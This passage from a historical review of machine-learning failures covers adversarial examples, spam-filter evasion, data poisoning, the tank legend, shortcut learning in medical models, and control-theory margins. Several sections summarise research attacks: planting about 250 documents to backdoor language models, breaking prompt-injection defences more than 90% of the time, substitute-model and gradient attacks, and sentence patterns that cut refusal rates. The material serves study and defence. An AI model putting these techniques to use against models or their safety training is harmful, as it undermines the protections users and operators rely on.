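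Vasconcelos traced the fault to the shape of the regions that a network assigns to each class. A sigmoid unit divides the input space in two along a flat boundary, and its output stays high on one side however far away the input lies. Training places these boundaries between the classes, because mistakes occur there, but nothing in training makes them enclose each class. He demonstrated this by training a network on two clusters of points in a plane and testing it on a grid across the whole plane. The network rejected a point unless one output exceeded the other by 0.65. It still classified the vast majority of points, even at the far edges of the grid, and rejected only those in a strip between the clusters.

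### Training on rubbish

Vasconcelos illustrates the practical risk with the "dog-paw test", which he takes from a 1992 paper by Smieja and Mühlenbein. A dog puts its paw on the writing surface of an unattended digit-reading device. The device should report that the input is not a digit, but nothing in its training makes it do so.

Linden and Kindermann's remedy was to add random patterns to the training set and teach the network to reject them. Others used the same method, including Bromley and Denker (1993) in *Improving Rejection Performance on Handwritten Digits by Training with "Rubbish"*. To measure how much it helped, Vasconcelos trained his own networks on 1,000 handwritten digits, then tested them on 2,000 new digits and 7,800 handwritten letters, which they were supposed to reject. A network accepted an input only if its highest output led the others by a set margin.

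| Required lead | Digits recognised, ordinary training | Digits recognised, random patterns added | Letters rejected, ordinary training | Letters rejected, random patterns added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 89.4% | 87.2% | 17% | 28% |
| 0.45 | 80.8% | 79.4% | 46% | 56% |
| 0.65 | 72.9% | 78.4% | 64% | 60% |

The method helped at most settings, but not at the strictest. Letters are a harsh test because no network can tell a handwritten O from a zero without context, and in one run the ordinary network accepted 288 of 300 Os as zeros. But Vasconcelos's main objection was that random patterns poorly represent the other inputs a network might receive. His input grid had 16 × 24 black or white pixels, which allows more than 10¹¹⁵ images, so a few thousand patterns of random dots provide little information about letters or other unexpected inputs.

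In 2015 Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune published the same finding for deep networks. Shalizi (2014), in *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers*, quotes their report that leading networks would assign unrecognisable images to familiar classes with 99.99% confidence, for instance by labelling white-noise static as a lion. The researchers made some of the images with an evolutionary algorithm that used the network's confidence as its fitness function, and others by gradient ascent on the input, which is the same method as network inversion.

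Vasconcelos's thesis closely anticipated the later result. It demonstrated the failure, explained it, and tested several remedies and their limits, which puts it at level 5. The later result did not require a new explanation, but it was still worth having, because one might have expected deep networks' far larger training sets or many more layers to fix a small network's fault.

Rejection also has a limit that the early work didn't reveal, because nobody was trying to evade the rejection rule. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) describes tests on a humanoid robot's vision system that recognised 28 household objects. One version of the system rejected any image whose deep-network features lay far from those of the training images. This worked only against slightly altered images. Larger alterations made an image's features indistinguishable from those of the wrong class, though the image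 still looked nothing like that class.

### Counterexamples near the boundary

In his 1992 post, Linden also described a use of inversion closer to adversarial examples. He wrote that inversion easily generates counterexamples, which lie very near the boundaries between classes. A person can then label them correctly and add them to the training set, and retraining moves the boundary. Jenq-Neng Hwang and colleagues had used the same idea in 1990 in a method called query learning, which searches for informative inputs near a boundary and obtains their labels.

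Based on its text alone, the post is only level 2, because it reports the counterexamples without showing an experiment. But it describes the whole cycle of attack, relabelling and retraining that deep learning researchers adopted more than twenty years later.

Inversion from random dots produces an input that doesn't look like anything. To get an adversarial example, the search has to start from a real input and stay close to it. Lu and colleagues stated this problem in 1999 as finding the input nearest to a chosen reference point among all those that produce a given output. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues posed almost the same problem for images in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). Given an image x and a wrong label, they looked for the smallest change r that made the network assign that label to x + r, with every pixel still between 0 and 1.

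Earlier researchers had tried to keep the search close to the starting input by adding a penalty for moving away from it. Lu and colleagues called this unreasonable because the penalty conflicts with the requirement to produce a particular output, and they showed that the search failed to converge for a network with six inputs. Szegedy and colleagues also used a penalty, and it worked well enough. They needed only to change the label, which is much easier than obtaining an exact output value.

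The change r turned out to be surprisingly small. For every image and network they tried, Szegedy and colleagues found an adversarial example that was hard to tell from the original. They got AlexNet to label a varied set of photographs as ostriches by changing the pixels by an average of about 0.0065, under 1% of the range from black to white. On handwritten digits, changes of about 0.06 reduced a network's accuracy to zero. Random noise more than ten times as large made the digits hardly readable but still left accuracy at 51%.

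Szegedy and colleagues found errors very close to the training examples, where researchers had assumed that a well-trained network was reliable. Earlier experience with random-looking false digits gave no reason to expect this, because Vasconcelos's explanation concerned regions far from any training example, where a network has no training data to constrain its output.

### Spam filters

Security researchers came to the problem through email. A simple learned spam filter is a linear classifier that gives every word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in a message, and blocks the message if the total is too high. Biggio and Roli date the first work on fooling a linear classifier to 2004, when Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues studied spam filters, followed closely by Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek. Both groups showed that a few well-chosen changes in wording could get a message through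 while leaving it readable. This works because a handful of words with large weights can decide the total.

Dalvi and colleagues also proposed simulating the attack, retraining the filter on the altered messages and repeating the process. In 2006 Amir Globerson and Sam Roweis trained classifiers to perform as well as possible after an opponent had deleted the most useful inputs, and tested them on spam and handwritten digits. Other researchers spread the weights more evenly across words, so that a spammer would have to change more of them. For linear classifiers, this literature had reached level 5 well before deep learning. Spammers were also finding tricks that the researchers' models did not cover. In 2005 they began to put their text inside images, and once filters could read the images, spammers covered the text with random noise.

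Many in the field hoped that nonlinear classifiers would be safer. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov built a detector for malicious PDF files and attacked it. Their most aggressive attack got only 0.025% of malicious files past a nonlinear version. They said they had no rigorous explanation for this robustness, but suspected that the nonlinear transformation was too hard to invert.

Biggio and his colleagues thought the attack was the wrong one because it suited linear classifiers. They computed the gradient of the classifier's output with respect to its input, then used it to change the input in ways that lowered the output. This defeated neural networks and nonlinear support vector machines, a leading kind of classifier at the time. Šrndić and Laskov later used the method to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable after all. Williams had published the same use of the gradient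 for neural networks 27 years before Biggio's paper. Anyone who knew the inversion papers had good reason to doubt that nonlinearity would offer much protection.

### Poisoned training data

An attacker who can't alter a model's input may be able to alter its training data, which is now called data poisoning. Biggio and Roli date the earliest such attacks to between 2006 and 2010. James Newsome and colleagues misled a system that learned to recognise malicious software. Blaine Nelson and colleagues sent a spam filter junk messages full of ordinary words, so that it learned to block legitimate email. Benjamin Rubinstein and colleagues fed meaningless traffic to a network anomaly detector, which taught it to accept traffic it should have flagged. Marco Barreno and colleagues set out a general classification in 2006 that covered attacks on both training data and finished models.

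These were working demonstrations, and the experimenters understood what caused the failures. In some cases they also had defences, such as removing suspicious training examples. The attacks mostly aimed to make a system useless. Backdoors in deep networks came later. A backdoored network behaves normally until its input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker, such as a sticker on a stop sign, and then makes the error the attacker wants.

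The old experiments gave little idea of how poisoning would scale. In October 2025 researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 planted documents were enough to give language models a simple backdoor that made them produce gibberish. The number hardly changed between models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters, so the attacker did not need to control a fixed share of the training data. Such a requirement would have made very large models hard to poison.

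### Whether the field began in 2014

Researchers often treat a 2014 conference paper by Szegedy and colleagues as the start of work on adversarial examples. Biggio and Roli call this a misconception. They point to the spam papers of 2004 and 2005, a 2007 workshop on the topic at a leading machine learning conference, and their own group's gradient attack, published in 2013. The 2013 paper included altered handwritten digits and covered an attacker who cannot see inside the target classifier. The attacker trains a substitute on similar data and alters inputs until they fool the substitute. Most of these inputs then fool the target too.

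Biggio and Roli would get some of the credit, so they aren't neutral, but evidence from an outsider supports them. In November 2014, the statistician Shalizi presented Szegedy and colleagues' paper to a machine learning reading group at Carnegie Mellon University. In his slides, he asked what adversarial examples would look like for other classifiers and wrote that someone should try a support vector machine. Biggio and colleagues had published that experiment the year before.

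Researchers proposed defending deep networks with distillation, which trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first. This hid the gradient that attackers relied on. Other researchers broke the defence by attacking a substitute model, and Biggio and Roli observe that this was essentially the technique they had described in 2013. A designer who had read the 2013 paper could have tried that attack before publishing the defence.

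Biggio and Roli's own starting date is open to the same complaint. They call the work of 2004 the first in the area, which leaves out Linden and Kindermann, who generated counterexamples to neural networks in 1989. Linden and Kindermann had no adversary in mind, but that seems a poor reason to exclude them, because Szegedy and colleagues didn't either. According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy and colleagues were trying to visualise what deep networks had learned. They had expected that changing a network's answer would require visible changes to the object or its background.

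This difference in purpose explains why the security researchers had not made the same discovery. A spammer's message must stay readable but need not look identical to the original, so researchers had little reason to look for the smallest possible change. Biggio and Roli argue that the smallest change is the wrong thing to study for security, because a real attacker would go further to be sure of success. That is fair advice for defending a filter, but only the tiny changes could show that networks with excellent test results do not match people's judgments of which images are similar.

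Two groups reported transfer between models, in which inputs made to fool one model also fool another. Biggio and Roli say that their experiment was the first to show it, at least for the same algorithm trained on different data. Szegedy and colleagues found it between networks of different designs, and between networks trained on entirely separate sets of examples. In their tests on digits, examples made for a network with 200 units in each hidden layer fooled a network with 100 in 20.3% of cases, but only 6.6% of those made for the smaller network fooled the larger one. Larger random noise caused no errors in either network.

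### Many small changes that add up

If adversarial examples were accidents of one network's training, they should not have transferred at all. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered a reason that did not depend on such accidents, and it begins with the same kind of classifier as the spam filters. A linear model computes the score

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

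where the x's are the inputs and the w's are the weights. Suppose that each input may change by at most ε. The score rises most if every input with a positive weight goes up by ε and every input with a negative weight goes down by ε. The total shift is then

ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn,

where m is the average size of the weights. No single input has changed by more than ε, but the shift grows in proportion to n, the number of inputs.

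Let ε be 0.01 and the average weight 0.1. With 100 inputs, the score shifts by at most 0.1. With 10,000 inputs, as in a grey image of 100 × 100 pixels, it can shift by 10. If the model turns its score into a probability with a sigmoid, that is enough to go from a score of −5, or 0.7%, to a score of 5, or 99.3%. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel. If all the weights are equally large, they typically shift the score by εm√n, which is only 0.1 for the same image. (The comparison assumes that weights do not shrink as inputs are added, which training may cause them to do.)

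The same formula shows why the spam researchers' remedy does not work for images. Suppose two linear classifiers have 100 inputs each. The first has a weight of 10 on one input and zero on the others, and the second has a weight of 1 on every input, so the squared weights add up to 100 in both. Changing one input by 1 can shift the first score by 10 but the second by only 1. Changing every input by 0.1 can shift the first score by only 1 but the second by 10. Spreading the weights therefore protects against an opponent who rewrites a few words, but exposes the classifier to one who adjusts every pixel. Biggio and Roli cite a theorem by Huan Xu and colleagues that makes this precise for linear support vector machines by matching each weight penalty to the kind of disturbance it guards against.

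Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are close enough to linear to be fooled by many small changes to their input. Designers favour nearly linear units because they are easier to train. One example is the LSTM, which was designed to deal with vanishing gradients, so part of the solution to one failure may have contributed to another. To test the idea, they changed every pixel by the same amount, up or down according to the gradient, in a single step. The error rate of a linear model that told 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%. A more complex network misread 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. The change to each pixel was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is quite visible, but people can still read the digits easily.

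The success of this crude method was their main evidence, but later work has complicated it. Many deep networks consist of many exactly linear pieces joined together. The strict form of the explanation requires an image and its adversarial version to fall on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they did not, and that the path between them was less linear than a path in a random direction. A looser form of the explanation could still hold, because a surface made of many pieces may slope the same way overall. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proves that a gradient step produces adversarial examples even in fully connected networks with random weights, so a network can be vulnerable without having learned anything wrong.

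A rival explanation is that the altered pixels carry real information. *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) describes a 2019 experiment by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues. They altered training images so that a network misclassified them, then labeled each image with the class the network had wrongly chosen. The labels looked wrong to people, but a new network trained on these images still classified up to 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with the 10% expected from guessing among the ten classes. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that correlate with those classes in normal photographs, though people do not notice them. Nothing in the inversion or spam papers suggested this possibility.

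### Retraining on the counterexamples

Goodfellow and colleagues' method needed only one step, so they could produce new adversarial examples throughout training and teach the network to classify them correctly. This technique, called adversarial training, cut the error rate on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size barely helped, with error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise. The adversarially trained network was still overconfident, with an average confidence of 81.4% in its remaining wrong answers.

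Goodfellow and colleagues remarked that adversarial training resembles a procedure in which a model selects new inputs for a person to label, except that a simple rule replaces the person by copying the original image's label. Described this way, adversarial training is Linden's cycle without the person. Copying the label works only because the changes to the image are small. A counterexample grown from random dots has no original whose label a program could copy, so in 1989 a person had to look at each one. Dalvi and colleagues had automated the cycle for spam in 2004, where they could assume that an altered spam message was still spam.

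Adversarial training remains one of the most dependable defences for image classifiers, but it is far from complete. *Comprehensive Assessment of the Performance of Deep Learning Classifiers* (2023) tested deep networks on altered images, as in Szegedy's problem, and on images from unknown classes, like the dog's paw, and found them surprisingly fragile. In 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reached about 74% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, under attacks that could change each pixel by about 3% of its range. Ordinary accuracy on the same photographs is close to 100%.

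Attackers of language models look for wording that makes a model ignore its safety training or obey instructions hidden in a document. In October 2025 Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested twelve recently published defences against such attacks and broke most of them more than 90% of the time. The designers had originally reported near-zero attack success rates for most of the defences. They had tested them against fixed or weak attacks that were not adapted to the defence, much as Šrndić and Laskov had tested their PDF detector in 2013.

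## Spurious features, from the tank story to pneumonia records

Unlike adversarial examples, spurious features cause errors without an attacker. The usual illustration is a story about the US Army, which wanted to detect tanks hidden among trees. Researchers trained a neural network on photographs of woods with and without tanks. It also did well on photographs they had held back for testing, but it failed on a new batch. Somebody eventually noticed that the researchers had photographed the tanks in one kind of weather and the empty woods in another, so the network had learned to recognise sunshine instead of tanks.

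Lecturers and textbook writers have repeated the tank story for more than thirty years, often dating it to the 1960s or 1980s. If the story is true, it describes one of the earliest known cases of a neural network relying on a spurious feature.

### Tracing the tank story

The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, collected versions of the tank story going back to 1992 and found no original source for any of them. The versions differ in almost every detail. The tanks are American, Soviet or made of plywood, and the network relies on the clouds, the shadows, the time of day or how the film was developed. The tanks appear in sunshine in a 1992 version and under cloud in one from 1998. One man remembered hearing the story in 1984 with pigeons in place of the network.

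The earliest printed version of the tank story that Gwern found is in a 1992 article by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, who introduced it as a "legend". Jeff Kaufman noticed in *Detecting Tanks* (2015) that Hubert Dreyfus repeated the passage almost word for word in a 1992 book, but left out "the legend of". Neither the article nor the book cites a source.

The story may have come from the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who said so in a 2013 email. About fifty years earlier, he wrote, he had attended a talk in Los Angeles on training a network to detect tanks in a picture. Afterwards he stood up and said that the picture with tanks was obviously from a sunny day and the one without them from a cloudy day. He suggested that the network might only have learned to tell bright from dim, but he did not mention anyone checking this.

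Gwern suspects that the talk was about a project at Philco-Ford by Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, who published a paper in 1964 on detecting tanks in aerial photographs. The paper reports no such failure. Kanal recalled in 1991 that the method had worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports, which kept the team from publishing its results. The team also processed its photographs with a filter that, according to a 1962 report from the project, removes overall brightness. A network given those images would have had trouble learning to tell them apart by the weather. Nobody has confirmed that this was the work Fredkin heard about, but the date and subject fit.

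At best, the tank story is a level 2 anecdote, and a poor one, since nobody can name the system. Dozens of retellings count as only one report if the tellers got it from each other, and people may have repeated it because it fit what they already thought about neural networks. Fredkin asked a good question about what a network might have learned, but his question isn't evidence of what it did learn.

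A similar legend may already be forming about a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Marco Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained it that way in 2016 to see whether people would spot the fault. Gwern found that within a year, a writer was describing it as a network that had gone wrong by accident.

Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning researcher, knew the tank story, but his team still made a similar mistake when it built a classifier for 54 classes of insects. Student workers photographed the specimens in alcohol, one class at a time, and the bubbles in the alcohol varied from day to day. The classifier was surprisingly accurate, but a map of the image regions it relied on showed that it identified the classes by the bubbles rather than the insects. Dietterich called this the oldest mistake in the book, "even if it was apocryphal", and advised researchers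 to always randomise the order in which they collect data.

Gwern accepts that models sometimes learn spurious features but doubts that this is common or serious, since people would otherwise cite real failures instead of a legend. He points to a 2011 study by Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros, in which a car detector's score fell from 57% to 36% when they tested it on another standard collection of photographs. Although that drop is large, the detector had clearly learned something about cars, which makes this example less worrying than the medical evidence.

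### Asthma and the risk of death

In the mid-1990s, researchers in Pittsburgh wanted to predict which pneumonia patients could safely recover at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) used the records of 14,199 adults treated for pneumonia at 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988, about 11% of whom had died. Clinical experts chose 46 items from each record, such as age, blood pressure and whether the patient had asthma. The team trained eight kinds of model on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

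The models included a neural network, logistic regression (a standard statistical method that weights each input and converts the total into a probability), and a program that learned if-then rules. The team used each model to select the patients with the highest predicted chance of survival, then counted how many of them had died. When the team selected about 30% of the patients, fewer than 1.5% of those had died, whichever model was used. Across all the settings the team compared, the eight error rates stayed within one percentage point of each other.

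The rule learner had also learned a rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana's slides in *Transparent ML* (2017) add that people with asthma often seek treatment sooner. A doctor who sent asthma patients home because of the rule would have denied them the care that lowered their risk.

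Testing on held-back patients could not expose this fault. Those patients had received the same care, so a model scored better if it ranked people with asthma as safe. In the tank story, a new batch of photographs reveals the mistake at once, but records of new patients from these hospitals would have tended to show the same misleading pattern.

Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) pointed out in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* that the records covered only people in hospital, so any model trained on them had learned to predict death in hospital. The project's doctors wanted a death rate of no more than about 1% among patients labelled low-risk. One set of rules met that standard, with 15 deaths among the 1,521 test patients it labelled low-risk, but all of those patients had been treated in hospital. Cooper and colleagues stated the necessary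 assumption, that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. The ideal test would be to assign patients to home or hospital at random, but they rejected this as unethical. Both papers proposed further work with records that included outpatients.

Caruana, who had worked on the original project, recalls that its most accurate models were neural networks. He and his colleagues compare models by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. On one pneumonia dataset the networks reached 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. On the 14,199 patients their lead was only about 0.02. But the project went ahead with logistic regression. The regression model had learned the same thing about asthma, but anyone could see the negative weight and change it. The team could have corrected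 the network on asthma too, for instance by retraining it without those patients, but they worried because they couldn't tell what else it had learned.

In 2015 Caruana and colleagues returned to the same patient data with a model that is accurate and easy to interpret. It sums a separate risk curve for each item of information and a few terms for pairs of items. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. In this model too, asthma lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. They suspected the same cause, since such patients may get earlier and more aggressive care. Patients with no recorded result for a common blood test also appeared safer, probably because doctors don't order it for people who look well.

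The team had been right to worry, because the 1990s project had missed the patterns for chest pain and lung disease. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a later talk, suggests that the old neural network had probably learned about chest pain and heart disease in the same way. Nobody knew because the rule learner happened not to produce rules about them.

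However, the asthma case anticipates modern failures less well than its reputation suggests. The project found the rule in the 1990s, but neither the 1995 nor the 1997 paper mentions it. Both papers give a correct general warning without an example of a failure, so they fit the scale awkwardly and are hard to rate above level 1. The published explanation of the case, with a repair, dates from 2015, three years after AlexNet.

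### A vehicle that followed the grass

Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University documented a similar problem with ALVINN, a small neural network he built in the late 1980s to steer a vehicle using 30 × 32 pixel camera images. He trained it on road images paired with the correct steering direction, first from simulated roads and later from a person driving.

Pomerleau reported in 1989 that the features the network used depended on the roads it had trained on. Its units responded to a whole road in a particular position if the training roads were all the same width, and to single edges if the width varied. He considered this an advantage because the programmer did not have to work out in advance which features mattered.

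The network could also learn the wrong features. Pomerleau told *Nature* in 2016 that during a test in 1991, the vehicle suddenly swerved as it approached a bridge, and he had to grab the wheel. By showing the network different images and watching its responses, he worked out that it had been using the grass beside the road as a guide, and the bridge had no grass.

His 1992 thesis has a chapter on "transitory features", his term for things near the road that come and go. He added artificial disturbances to the training images so that the network could not depend on the scenery. This work reaches level 5 because it includes a real failure, an explanation and a remedy. It is a far better warning than the tank story, partly because it actually happened.

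### How one cue blocks another

By 1972, psychologists studying animals had a precise explanation for why a learner would settle on the grass when the road itself was in view. A few years earlier, Leon Kamin had taught rats that a noise meant an electric shock was coming. He then presented the noise together with a light, followed by the same shock. When he later showed them the light alone, the rats hardly reacted. Other rats, which had experienced the noise and light together from the start, strongly feared the light. Kamin called the effect blocking, because learning about the noise had blocked learning about the light.

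Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner explained blocking with a simple rule. Each cue has a strength V, which measures how far the animal expects the outcome because of that cue. After every trial, the strength of each cue that was present changes by

ΔV = r(λ − ΣV).

Here λ is 1 if the outcome occurred and 0 if it did not, ΣV is the summed strength of all the cues present, and r is a learning rate, higher for more noticeable cues. The animal learns from the difference between what happened and what all the cues together led it to expect.

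Suppose cue A already has a strength of 1 and cue B has none. When they appear together and the outcome follows, the difference is 1 − (1 + 0) = 0, so B's strength doesn't change, however many times the trial is repeated. If instead both start from zero with a learning rate of 0.2, each gains 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 on the first trial. The sum is then 0.4, so on the second trial each gains 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 and reaches 0.32. The gains keep shrinking as the sum approaches 1 and each cue's strength approaches one half.

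Cues with unequal rates share the total in proportion to those rates. Suppose the tank photographs have two cues, brightness with a rate of 0.4 and the shape of a tank with a rate of 0.1. If every photograph of a tank is bright and every photograph of empty woods is dull, brightness ends up with a strength of 0.8 and the tank shape with 0.2. A sunny photograph of empty woods then scores 0.8, and a photograph of a tank on a dull day scores 0.2. With the cut-off at 0.5, the learner gets both wrong, although it classified every training photograph correctly.

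Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff had published essentially the same rule for machines in 1960. Their delta rule trains a network with a single layer of weights. It changes the weight on input i by

Δwᵢ = η(t − Σwⱼxⱼ)xᵢ,

where t is the correct output, the x's are the inputs and η is the learning rate. Set x to 1 for a cue that is present and 0 for one that is absent, and this becomes the Rescorla–Wagner rule, with weights for strengths and t for λ. (Rescorla and Wagner also let the rate differ between cues.) The delta rule is gradient descent on the squared error ½(t − Σwⱼxⱼ)², because the slope of that error with respect to wᵢ is −(t − Σwⱼxⱼ)xᵢ. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto pointed out the equivalence in 1981.

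In 2020, Mohammad Pezeshki and colleagues described a close relative of blocking in deep learning, which they called gradient starvation. Once a network can fit its training labels using some of the available features, the loss becomes small, and so does the gradient it needs to learn the others. As in Kamin's rats, all the features share one error, and whichever reduces it first leaves less for the rest. The match is not exact, because the usual classification loss never quite reaches zero, so the network keeps learning the neglected features, but more and more slowly. Pezeshki and colleagues proposed penalising large output scores during training to counter this.

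The old rule also takes the list of cues as given, but a deep network constructs its own features. In 2020 Harshay Shah and colleagues built datasets in which both simple and complex features predicted the label, and found that networks could rely entirely on the simplest feature and ignore the others. For a deep network, a "noticeable" cue seems to be one that its layers can compute easily, and Rescorla and Wagner's paper doesn't indicate which cues those would be.

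Rescorla and Wagner were explaining how animals learn and did not regard blocking as a fault. Read strictly, their paper is only an analogy (level 1). Combined with Sutton and Barto's observation, it becomes an explained mechanism for linear networks (level 4), and anyone could have derived the sunshine-detecting tank classifier from the two in 1981.

### Regularities that need recoding

Brightness is easy to find because it correlates directly with the label. In *Trading spaces*, Clark and Thornton (1997) described regularities that a learner can find only after recoding the data. For instance, the right answer may depend on whether two inputs are equal, even though neither input alone predicts it. The number of possible recodings is unlimited, so they argued that a learner without guidance cannot search them all. It will find the surface regularities and miss the relational ones.

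The test case was parity, in which the learner has to decide whether a row of bits contains an odd number of ones. The learner trains on 15 of the 16 four-bit patterns, and the one left out is 0001, which is odd. The four patterns that differ from 0001 by a single bit are all even, which suggests that 0001 is even too. Its individual bits also suggest this. Half of the eight patterns that end in 1 are odd, but without 0001 only three of the remaining seven are. The same is true of patterns with 0 in the first, second or third place.

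Clark and Thornton thought that people and animals get around this by reusing representations from earlier learning or from their culture, which reduces searching. The journal printed their article with replies from other researchers. In one, *Trading spaces: A promissory note to solve relational mapping problems* (1997), the psychologist Karl Haberlandt objected that this solved the puzzle only in outline and that the general-purpose algorithm they promised did not yet exist.

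Bullinaria, in *Constraining Solution Space to Improve Generalization*, accepted their main conclusion but thought a simpler remedy would often work. He tried random weights in a small network until he found 20 settings that got 15 of the 16 parity patterns right. This took 11.8 billion attempts, and all 20 networks got the pattern he had left out wrong. He then required each unit to give the same weight to all four inputs, which cut the number of adjustable values from 25 to 13. The search then took 16.3 million attempts, and every solution got the left-out pattern right.

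The constraint works because such a network can respond only to the number of ones, so it has to treat 0001 like 0010, which was in its training data. Symmetry alone would not settle 0000 or 1111, because no other pattern has the same number of ones. Bullinaria argued that a mild assumption, which evolution might plausibly build in, can replace a full recoding. If so, he added, the line between surface and relational problems becomes rather fuzzy. But someone has to know that symmetry suits parity before imposing it.

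Later work supports Clark and Thornton's view that relational rules are hard to learn, but it also shows that networks can learn them without being given a recoding. In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues trained small networks on part of a table of modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. The networks first memorised the entries they were given and, after much more training, began to fill in the missing ones correctly. The same year, Boaz Barak and colleagues showed that ordinary gradient descent can learn the parity of a few bits hidden among many, although the number of steps grows about as fast as for an exhaustive search.

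The kind of help Clark and Thornton had in mind makes a great difference. Also in 2022, Noam Wies and colleagues proved that parity on long strings becomes learnable if the training examples include intermediate results, such as the parity of the first two bits, then of the first three. Writing out reasoning step by step helps language models in a similar way. Clark and Thornton's article belongs at level 5 because it explains the failure and states when to expect it. However, "hard to find" would have been a safer claim than "missed".

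### Shortcuts in medical, vision and language models

Researchers now usually call reliance on spurious features "shortcut learning", a term that Robert Geirhos and colleagues popularised in 2020. By then medical imaging had produced a documented version of the tank story. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34% of the images from one system and about 1% of those from the other. The network's AUC was 0.931 on new images from the same two systems but 0.815 on images from a third. A network could also identify an X-ray's hospital system almost perfectly. Ranking patients by hospital system alone would have achieved an AUC of 0.861.

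The asthma problem appeared again in 2020, when Luke Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a network that detected collapsed lungs on X-rays. Many of the patients already had a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The network's AUC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without one, the patients doctors most need help finding. In both cases, the model had learned from treatment decisions that doctors would not yet have made when they used it.

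Researchers have therefore found the real examples Gwern asked for, at least in medicine. He was partly right to expect that large and varied training sets would gradually eliminate shortcuts, since a current image model would not get very far using brightness alone. But the broader models of 2025 still used other shortcuts.

In September 2025 Yu Gu and colleagues at Microsoft tested leading models on medical questions that come with an image. On a set from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, OpenAI's GPT-5 answered about 81% correctly with the images and about 68% without them. Some of those answers could legitimately come from the text, which often describes the patient, so the researchers selected 175 questions that a person could not answer without the image. Without the images, GPT-5 still got more than a third of these right, compared with the 20% expected from guessing among five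 options, so a high score on such a test is poor evidence that a model can read a scan.

An Vo and colleagues tested leading models in 2025 on pictures that contradict common knowledge, such as a dog with five legs or an Adidas logo with four stripes. The models counted correctly in only about 17% of cases, though they had no trouble with the ordinary versions. Blocking is one possible explanation. If "dog" predicts "four legs" almost perfectly in the training data, a model has little left to learn from counting. Removing the background improved accuracy considerably, so the background contributed to the errors.

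Chantal Shaib and colleagues showed in 2025 that language models learn to associate certain sentence patterns with certain topics, and that the pattern can override the meaning. A model that had learned to answer "France" to "Where is Paris located?" gave the same answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same sequence of parts of speech but makes no sense. Sentence patterns can also make safety training less effective. When the researchers added a pattern from a harmless type of task to 1,000 harmful requests, one open model's refusal rate fell from 40% to 2.5%.

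## Errors from wrong models in control and value learning

The pneumonia models were unreliable because patients in hospital records get different care from patients at home. Control engineers run a similar risk whenever the machine they build behaves slightly differently from the equations they used to design it.

A controller is a device or program that keeps a machine doing what its operators want, such as an autopilot that holds an aircraft level. Engineers call the machine the plant. In feedback control, the controller measures what the plant is doing and acts to reduce any difference from the target. The gain is how strongly it reacts to a given error. A low gain corrects errors slowly, but a high gain can make the plant overshoot its target. This happens because every plant takes time to respond, and the error may have passed by the time a strong correction takes effect. The next correction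 overshoots the other way, and if each swing is larger than the last, the system is unstable.

Real motors and valves never match the equations exactly, so engineers want to know the gain margin, which is how far the actual gain can differ from the assumed one before the system becomes unstable.

### An optimal controller with no guaranteed margin

By the 1970s engineers could calculate the best controller for a given model using linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control. The designer supplies linear equations for the system being controlled, the strength of the random disturbances, and an objective that penalises squared errors and squared effort. The resulting controller combines a filter, which estimates the system's state from noisy measurements, with a regulator, which acts on that estimate.

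When the regulator can measure the full state directly, theory guarantees a large margin, so the system stays stable even if the gain falls to just over half its assumed value or rises without limit. It was not known whether any margin was still guaranteed once the filter was added. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978), whose entire abstract reads "There are none," gave a counterexample showing that the guarantee is lost.

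The plant in Doyle's example has only two state variables, and the designer chooses two numbers. One, q, sets how heavily the cost penalises errors, and the other, σ, is the assumed strength of the disturbances. Let f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ), and suppose that the real actuator is m times as strong as the model assumes. The system can be stable only if

d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df > 0 and 1 + (1 − m)df > 0.

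Both conditions hold when the model is exact and m = 1. If q = σ = 60, then f = d = 10 and df = 100. The second condition then fails if the actuator is more than 1% stronger than assumed, and the first fails if it is more than 8% weaker. Increasing q and σ can bring both limits on m arbitrarily close to 1. Doyle remarked that engineers had often raised q and σ because they believed this made a design less sensitive.

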